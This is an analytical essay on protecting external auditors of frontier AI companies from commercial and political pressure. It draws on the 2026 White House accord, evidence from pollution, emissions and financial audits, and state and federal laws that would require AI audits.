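# How to Keep External Auditors of Frontier AI Developers Independent of Commercial and Political Pressure

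## Who audits frontier AI developers, and how they can be pressured

In an external audit of an AI company, an outside body examines whether the company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. The auditor works from information the public cannot see, such as internal test results, security records and interviews with staff. Accountants and security assessors have worked this way for decades, but the practice has barely begun for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue.

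In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It also doesn't define what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the September accord behind the pledge leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep their word with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules. But the summary of the two-page accord by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, supports her objection. In it, the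 companies commit to an independent external "auditor or evaluator" without any test of independence.

The omission matters because an outsider learns something from a favourable report only if the same auditor could have issued an unfavourable one.

### Audits, evaluations and independence

"Auditor" and "evaluator" describe different jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a paper by more than forty authors from evaluation groups, universities and policy institutes, gives the fullest definitions. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, though many people in the field use the word more narrowly, for a test of what a model can or will do. A frontier AI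 auditor does both, verifying the developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

An audit has to cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A test of the flagship chatbot may be accurate while the company runs a riskier model internally, or loosens a filter the week after the test. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. These are the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. A company can therefore get a good report without asking anyone to lie, by keeping the audit's scope narrow.

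Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit can support. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, plus some internal information about it | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
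| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, deeper access to key systems | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Accredited auditors, waiting periods for staff who change sides, several sources of revenue, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; the inner workings of all models and authority to examine any decision | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Payment from a source other than the developer; an oversight body that receives unredacted reports |
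| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Several audit teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. The independence rules are stricter at higher levels, which makes sense where the stakes are also higher. The weakness is that AAL-1 auditors, who largely take the company's statements at face value, also have the least protection against pressure from it.

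Accountants distinguish independence in fact, which means an auditor's judgment is actually free of outside influence, from independence in appearance, which means the circumstances would let an informed outsider believe it is. Regulators cannot directly observe whether an auditor's judgment is free of influence, so the rules mostly address circumstances. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count revenue from one client as material when it could reasonably be seen as a threat to independence, without requiring proof that the money changed a finding. Such rules can therefore fail an honest auditor or pass a pliable one.

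Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors of frontier AI developers had only the access that any customer has. Those with more access worked under custom, confidential contracts, and some developers did not name them publicly. Most assessments examined a model at one point in time and covered little about how the company makes decisions or what happens when it updates the system. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

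### Four kinds of audit body

Commercial assurance firms examine a client's controls for a fee. Schellman, which built its business in cybersecurity assessment, now offers accredited AI assurance. Such firms know how to test governance and evidence, but Desai concedes that this does not qualify them to judge model behaviour, and that skill in testing models does not qualify anyone to judge a company's controls.

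Non-profit evaluators have technical backgrounds. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at AAL-1. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, so this rating is not fully independent. A non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy, but it still needs the developer's permission to conduct an audit.

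Licensed private verifiers are organisations that a government authorises to audit developers and can, in principle, bar from auditing. In AI policy they are usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Finance already uses this model. Private firms audit companies listed on US stock exchanges under the oversight of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created in the reforms that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI that could set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation.

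Other auditors are government institutes and regulators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such an institute may be able to test only with the developer's agreement, whereas a regulator can have legal powers to compel cooperation.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors under public oversight. They think that governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and that private auditing also avoids concentrating power over AI. Several of them work for organisations that could expect to do such audits, but the argument about concentrated power does not depend on that interest, and the recent history of CAISI gives it some support.

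### Commercial pressure

A developer can first apply pressure when it selects an auditor. If one firm proposes to examine models in internal use and another is content to examine only the public chatbot, the developer can hire the second and still truthfully announce an external audit. Auditors can learn from such choices which proposals win contracts, even if the developer never explains why it rejected a bid.

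Fees can put pressure on auditors in several ways. The crudest is the contingent fee, whose existence or size depends on the auditor's conclusion. Price competition is a subtler pressure. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor wants rules under the accord partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Dependence on a few large clients is harder to avoid. Brundage and colleagues connect it with the audit failures at Enron and at the German payments company Wirecard, and note that other fields usually treat it as a warning sign when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few clients that a specialist firm may be unable to stay below that threshold. If all six signatories hired the same firm at the same price, and the firm had no other business, each would supply about 17% of its revenue.

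Even when an auditor's fee is fixed and doesn't depend on the result, the auditor can still hope for future work. A developer that releases new models every few months can offer repeat contracts, which puts pressure on the auditor even if nobody mentions them. The next contract may also be for advice. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design safety controls and then audits them. The firm would be assessing its own work, and a harsh report would expose its own design failures.

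An auditor who owns shares in a developer loses money if a finding delays a release. Many of the people best able to audit frontier developers own shares in one, often because they used to work there, and they may find the shares hard to sell at short notice while the company is private.

Job moves can also compromise an evaluator's independence. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who recently left may be judging the work of former colleagues. Evaluators can also grow close to a developer's staff without changing employer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to embed outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that he expects the auditors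 to get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as useless as none, so keeping auditors at a distance would not solve the problem by itself.

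The last channel of commercial pressure is access, which can affect even auditors who take no money. A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it after an unwelcome report, or choose a different auditor next time. It may also control what auditors publish. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. He ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this limit will hold, because she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

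### Political pressure

A government institute does not sell its services to developers, so it is largely free of the pressure that comes from being chosen and paid by them. Instead, it answers to politicians. CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was exposed to political pressure in several ways within a year.

Control over appointments determines who leads the body and whether it has a leader at all. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), so the departure is not evidence of interference. The vacancy still affected CAISI's independence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US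 center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the office had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

The clearest case of alleged removal is that of Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, who left in April after less than a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) recounts that unnamed sources told the Washington Post the administration had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. Motives in such a case are hard to sort out, because past employment at a developer is a real conflict of interest for an auditor and also a convenient ground for removing someone whose old employer is out of favour.

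A government can also put pressure on a public auditor through its budget. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a public body would need $6 million or more to audit the six signatories once at AAL-2. A government that disliked the results could cut that sum from the next budget without mentioning the findings, and a body as small as CAISI, which ABC News calls "tiny", would have little other spending to cut instead.

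A reorganisation can move an evaluator's work elsewhere without abolishing the evaluator. In July 2026 the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The federal bodies named as participants included the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security but not CAISI, Сизов reports. There may have been good administrative reasons for this, but an evaluator that loses a task this way has no decision to appeal against.

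Officials can apply pressure most directly by giving instructions in individual cases. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restriction before the end of the month, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The secretary's decision concerned a company, and the report does not describe any order to an auditor. But CAISI is part of the same department, and its staff would have needed firm legal protection to publish a test that contradicted him, whether it showed the models to be safer or more dangerous than he had judged.

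A government that licenses private auditors can put political pressure on them by threatening their licences. Having a regulator choose and pay the auditor reduces the developer's influence through selection, fees and repeat business, but it gives whoever controls the regulator influence over the auditor. Auditors therefore need safeguards against commercial and political pressure at the same time.

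| Channel | How it can bend an audit | Safeguard meant to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires the least demanding auditor | A neutral party chooses or assigns the auditor; standard terms of engagement |
| Fees | The auditor fears losing a large client, or cuts corners to match a low bid | Ban on contingent fees; payment through a levy or pooled fund; limits on revenue from one client; inspection of audit quality |
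| Future work | The auditor softens findings to win the next contract | Fixed terms and rotation; ban on selling advice to audited companies |
| Shareholdings | A bad report costs the auditor money | Ban on direct holdings for lead auditors; public register of interests |
| Jobs | Staff favour a past or future employer | Cooling-off periods, during which nobody may move between auditor and developer |
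| Access to models | The developer shuts out critics or redacts their findings | Legal right to information and to publish; outside review of redactions |
| Appointment | Politicians install a loyal head, or none | Published qualifications; fixed terms; shared power of appointment |
| Dismissal | Officials fear for their posts | For-cause removal protection, which allows dismissal only on stated grounds such as neglect of duty |
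| Budget | A cut follows an unwelcome finding | Multi-year funding or a levy outside the annual budget |
| Reorganisation | Tasks move to a more obedient office | Statutory mandate, which a minister cannot withdraw at will |
| Instructions in individual cases | A minister dictates the result for one company | Ban on such instructions; published decisions with facts and reasons |

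## What happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors

In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently. The effect of this arrangement is hard to measure because there is usually no alternative to compare it with, so the researchers worked with an Indian regulator to create one and randomly assigned factories to it. Their experiment is the strongest evidence available. Studies of other industries have mostly had to rely on patterns in existing records.

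### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits the plant in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and boiler fumes, and files a report with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses the auditor and the two agree on a price. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

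Before the experiment, auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants in the control group paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

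The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules as a control group. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. They assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks.

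In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings to make pollutants comparable. They averaged the results into one score per auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

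Late in the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants, which let Duflo and colleagues check audits done under the old system. The legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of the control plants as within the limit, but the repeat readings put 59% of them over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with most just under the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. This suggests that auditors were inventing numbers, since overstating a client's pollution would not help the client.

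| Measure | Control plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust and soot readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found in that range.

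Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly, so recruiting better firms can't explain the change. The comparison is less certain after Duflo and colleagues adjust for each plant's actual pollution, because they had repeat measurements for only a small share of the readings. The adjusted estimate is in the same direction but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

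Plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator responding severely mainly to extreme violations, so honest reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over.

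Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator responded to the results by changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Why the experiment cannot credit one change

Every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the reforms would work alone. If auditors earned more, they could keep the extra money or return some to the client. If a pool paid them but plants still chose, plants could keep choosing lenient auditors. Repeat measurements would do little while a reputation for leniency still won contracts. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of doing the work.

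There are some hints about the effects of individual parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the bonus started for everyone at once, so other changes that year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at a control plant also reported more accurately at other control plants, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. These results give no basis for expecting an 80% fall in false reports from an AI audit regime that copies only the pooled payment.

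### Fixed prices and lenient car testers

Plants in Gujarat both chose their auditors and bargained over the price, so either could have compromised the audits. Vehicle emissions testing in New York State separates the two, because drivers choose the testing station but the state fixes the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 licensed stations between 2007 and 2010. The fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

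Most stations also repair cars, and drivers whose car failed the test were 11% less likely to return the following year. A station therefore has a reason to pass a dirty car, even though it gains nothing on the test itself. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one ordinary model. Garages typically make a gross margin of about half on that work, so the test fee is trivial by comparison.

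One study compared pass rates at car inspection stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the neighbourhood and for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of a little under 0.1 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, that is equivalent to each extra rival letting through roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail.

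Rivals were not assigned to stations at random, so areas with many stations could differ in unrecorded ways that explain the leniency. Bennett and colleagues give good evidence against this. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. The effect was concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the testing rules give mechanics more room to cheat, and it almost vanished in newer cars. New stations, which have to win customers from established ones, responded most strongly to competition.

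The problem persisted despite official checks. The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations in 2010, and 66 stations lost their licences that year. A fixed fee did not solve it either, because drivers could still go to another station.

### Factory auditors and credit rating agencies

Clothing, toy and electronics brands use outside auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, underpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 of these audits, carried out by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid.

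Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with each other, so the result doesn't simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. Still, the brands usually decided who paid, and they did not choose at random. The study also had no repeat visits like those in Gujarat, so a low count is only indirect evidence that the auditors missed or overlooked something.

Auditors also recorded fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men. Short and colleagues had expected returning auditors to record fewer violations because they tend to look where they looked last time and may come to see things as the managers do. This result gives some support to Chiodo's worry about evaluators who become comfortable at an AI company. The result on experience and training matters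 too, because an auditor with no financial tie to a developer can still miss problems through inexperience or poor training.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams within one agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-minded ratings team, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades.

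More competition among credit rating agencies did not help either. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market, and Bennett and colleagues note that this inflation left investors with less accurate information. None of this evidence is experimental, but it is unlikely that borrowers, factories and drivers all happened to deserve better results exactly where the people judging them had more to lose.

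### Bias without dishonesty

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most biased auditing is unintentional, unlike inventing pollution readings. In their theory of "moral seduction", professionals slowly come to favour the client's view while sincerely believing that they are objective. They developed the theory after the accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, and it rests largely on earlier psychological experiments.

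People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically, usually without realising it. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which trained professionals were as prone to this as anyone else. People are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors who only have to accept or reject a client's figures are in that position, so Moore and colleagues want them to make independent assessments.

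An auditor's small concessions can lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. At each step the auditor weighs a certain and immediate loss from objecting, such as an angry client, against a penalty for approving that may never come.

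In experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), affiliation with an interested party influenced participants' judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

If the theory is right, several common remedies are weak, including disclosure. A reader who learns that an auditor has a conflict of interest still doesn't know how far to discount the report, and people can be influenced even by advice they know is slanted. Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers gave more biased advice when the recipients knew about the conflict, perhaps because the advisers felt they had given fair warning. The experiment shows that disclosing a conflict is a poor substitute for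 removing it, though it involved advice between individuals and so is not evidence that a published register of auditors' interests would backfire.

Professional honour has a similar weakness. In 2000 Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have meant it, but an unconsciously biased auditor would give the same assurance, so it is not evidence that an auditor is unbiased. Because bias can be unconscious, it also does little good to wait for proof of corruption before changing the rules. At the SEC's hearings that year, commissioners looked for an email or memo that proved deliberate bias, and the accounting firms pointed out that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues compare this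 to demanding proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer.

Some researchers have argued that auditors cannot be independent, as in the 1997 MIT Sloan Management Review article *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. The Gujarat results count against a literal reading of that title, because the same firms reported much more truthfully as soon as their incentives changed. But those firms were reporting pollutant concentrations, which an auditor either measures or makes up. Whether a company's accounts give a fair picture is partly a matter of judgment, which leaves far more room for sincere error in the client's favour. Duflo and colleagues showed that changes to pay and inspection can greatly reduce false measurements, but no comparable experiment has shown that they do the same for biased judgments.

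### Reputation and lost expertise

A serious counterargument is that an audit is valuable to a company only if outsiders believe it, so an auditor known for leniency should eventually lose its clients. A large audit firm has even more reason to resist pressure, because giving in to one client puts its business with all the others at risk. Moore and colleagues trace this argument to work by DeAngelo and Simunic in the 1980s and call the evidence on it inconclusive. Some researchers found that people see well-known firms as more independent, but others found that a firm's size had no effect.

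Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but this evidently did not keep auditors honest. They think reputation probably works better where a few large audit firms dominate, although they add that recent American experience shows even very concentrated markets can fail without oversight. Moore and colleagues suggest one reason is that a firm may be able to afford to lose a client, but the career of the partner in charge can depend on that one account. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, senior management overruled an internal standards group that had objected to the treatment of Enron's accounts.

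The disagreement is largely about whose opinion matters to the auditor. A reputation for rigour brings an auditor business if investors, insurers or regulators read the reports carefully and reward companies that hire strict auditors. In New York, the customers were drivers, so car inspectors gained business from a reputation for passing cars.

Research on accountants is more mixed than the scandals might suggest. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire lowers the quality of audits, and that studies of consulting fees conflict. Their critic Nelson argued that society should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The Gujarat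 experiment, published seven years later, supplied some of the missing data and supports the case for reform, though it studied pollution audits rather than financial ones.

The evidence on forced rotation, which requires a company to change its audit firm after a set number of years, is more evenly balanced. Moore and colleagues support it because it interrupts the process by which small concessions grow into large ones, and they cite several studies in which audits got worse the longer the auditor worked with the client. Opponents say that a new auditor needs time to understand a complicated business and may miss things at first. Moore and colleagues think this risk is exaggerated but admit that research on forced rotation is mixed. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors should serve for more than one year where learning a client's books takes a lot of work.

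Gujarat's old rules already set a three-year limit on how long an auditor could keep a client, and false reports were still routine. Rotation alone can't do much if the client picks the next auditor, since a record of leniency helps to win the next job. In the factory audits, familiar auditors found fewer violations, but so did inexperienced ones. Changing auditors therefore helps only if the replacement is about as skilled, which may be hard to arrange in frontier AI because few people have the expertise.

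### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Auditors, testers and raters of very different kinds have favoured whoever could give them more work, and AI auditors probably would too, since there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise. It is much harder to predict how large the bias would be, or whether the Gujarat reforms would also succeed in AI auditing.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was easy and many readings could show how accurate each firm was. Only six companies signed the December pledge, so a 20% sample would be about one company per round, too few to rank auditors by accuracy unless the checks cover many separate findings within each audit. Losing one client would also hurt a specialist AI auditor more than a certified team in Gujarat, which could audit up to fifteen plants a year. But AI audits are likely to attract much more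 public attention than reports on textile plants, which makes concern for reputation more likely to keep auditors honest.

AI auditors also have less settled standards to apply than the auditors in Gujarat, who compared pollution readings with a legal limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones. It also finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods. Auditors who must decide what risk is acceptable without an agreed criterion can easily defend a lenient answer, even to themselves, so the theory of unconscious bias is more relevant to AI than it was to pollution readings. The New York results are consistent with this, since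 competition corrupted the tests that left mechanics the most discretion and hardly affected the others.

A wrong finding may also be much harder to expose in an AI audit. In Gujarat, a second team could return within days and measure the same pipe. Some parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. Another evaluator can rerun a test of what a model can do, provided the developer gives it the same version of the model and the same access. But if an auditor concludes that a company's safeguards keep the risk of a catastrophe very low, and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the auditor was right or the company was lucky. A disaster can expose such an error, as has happened with factory audits. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them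 trapped behind locked emergency exits.

Nobody can repeat some parts of an AI audit. This weakens the reputation argument, because an auditor's reputation suffers only from mistakes that other people discover. It also limits accuracy bonuses, which require a true value to compare with the auditor's answer. For these parts, there is a stronger case for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor, but less evidence that this would be enough.

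Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution when they expected the regulator to punish them. Under a voluntary pledge, a developer may face little more than bad publicity, even if its auditor honestly reports a poor result.

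## Writing the audit duty and the auditor's powers into law

Where audits are voluntary, a developer can legally narrow the audit, drop the auditor after a harsh report, or never hire one. A statutory mandate, which neither a company nor a minister can withdraw at will, removes those choices or at least penalizes them. Most other safeguards depend on this mandate. A ban on contingent fees, for example, does little good if the developer can choose not to be audited.

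An audit law must specify which companies it covers, what the auditor examines, how often, against which standard, and what happens to a company that refuses. If the law leaves any of these open, the developer and its auditor settle it in their contract, and the developer usually has more bargaining power.

Illinois enacted the first US law to require such audits. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, obliges large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but DLA Piper (2026) singles out the audit provisions as the prominent difference. Another California measure, SB 813, provides for the state to designate private verifiers but expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit.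 In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a two-tier federal audit duty. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers bring in outsiders to evaluate their models.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What the outsider examines | How often | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's controls work | Not fixed | None |
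| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Compliance with the Act; internal controls | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whatever a willing developer submits | Not fixed | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (proposed) | Same computing threshold; revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Compliance with the developer's own framework; internal controls | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Up to $1 million a day |
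| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (proposed) | Same computing threshold; revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | All of the above, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour | When the developer assesses a model, with exceptions | None under the Code itself; fines for breaching the AI Act |

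### What the accord leaves to the companies

Under the accord of 29 September 2026, the companies agree to four layers of control. Staff monitor the models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

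According to Stan, the deadlines the companies accepted in December give each company until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for its safety controls in place, a month after it is due to hire its auditor. The auditor may therefore agree on the scope and price of the work before anyone knows what it will be checking. The companies also write those standards themselves, so a developer could learn what its auditor is likely to criticise and then set standards that avoid that criticism.

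The auditor's task has also become vaguer. In the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which the auditor could do by testing one model without examining the controls. There is no deadline for a finished report, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and truthfully say for years that the audit is under way.

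The accord does have the advantage of speed. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, and a company that starts early may find problems while they are cheap to fix. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The signatories also accepted that turning the accord's measures into law may eventually make sense. But a trial audit is most useful to the public if the company publishes the results even when they are bad, and the companies have not promised to do that.

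### Which companies the laws cover

Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Illinois bases its other threshold only on revenue, while the federal bill also counts spending.

Illinois's test of $500 million in yearly revenue does not cover a company that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training but sells very little. The lower federal tier would cover most such companies, since $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year. It would still not cover a laboratory that has yet to sell anything, however capable its models are. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $900 million on AI in three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

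Thresholds can also change. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. This fits poorly with the bill's instruction that the official take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower that threshold. As drafted, the official could exempt companies but could not add those that become able to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold.

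A company just above a limit would have a reason to lobby to raise it. The bill offers some protection because the official would have to consult the public on any change, wait at least 180 days before it took effect, and publish the basis for a decision at least every two years. Giving the official power to both raise and lower the limits would protect the audit duty better.

### Testing a model is not auditing a company

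The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's binding AI Act. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

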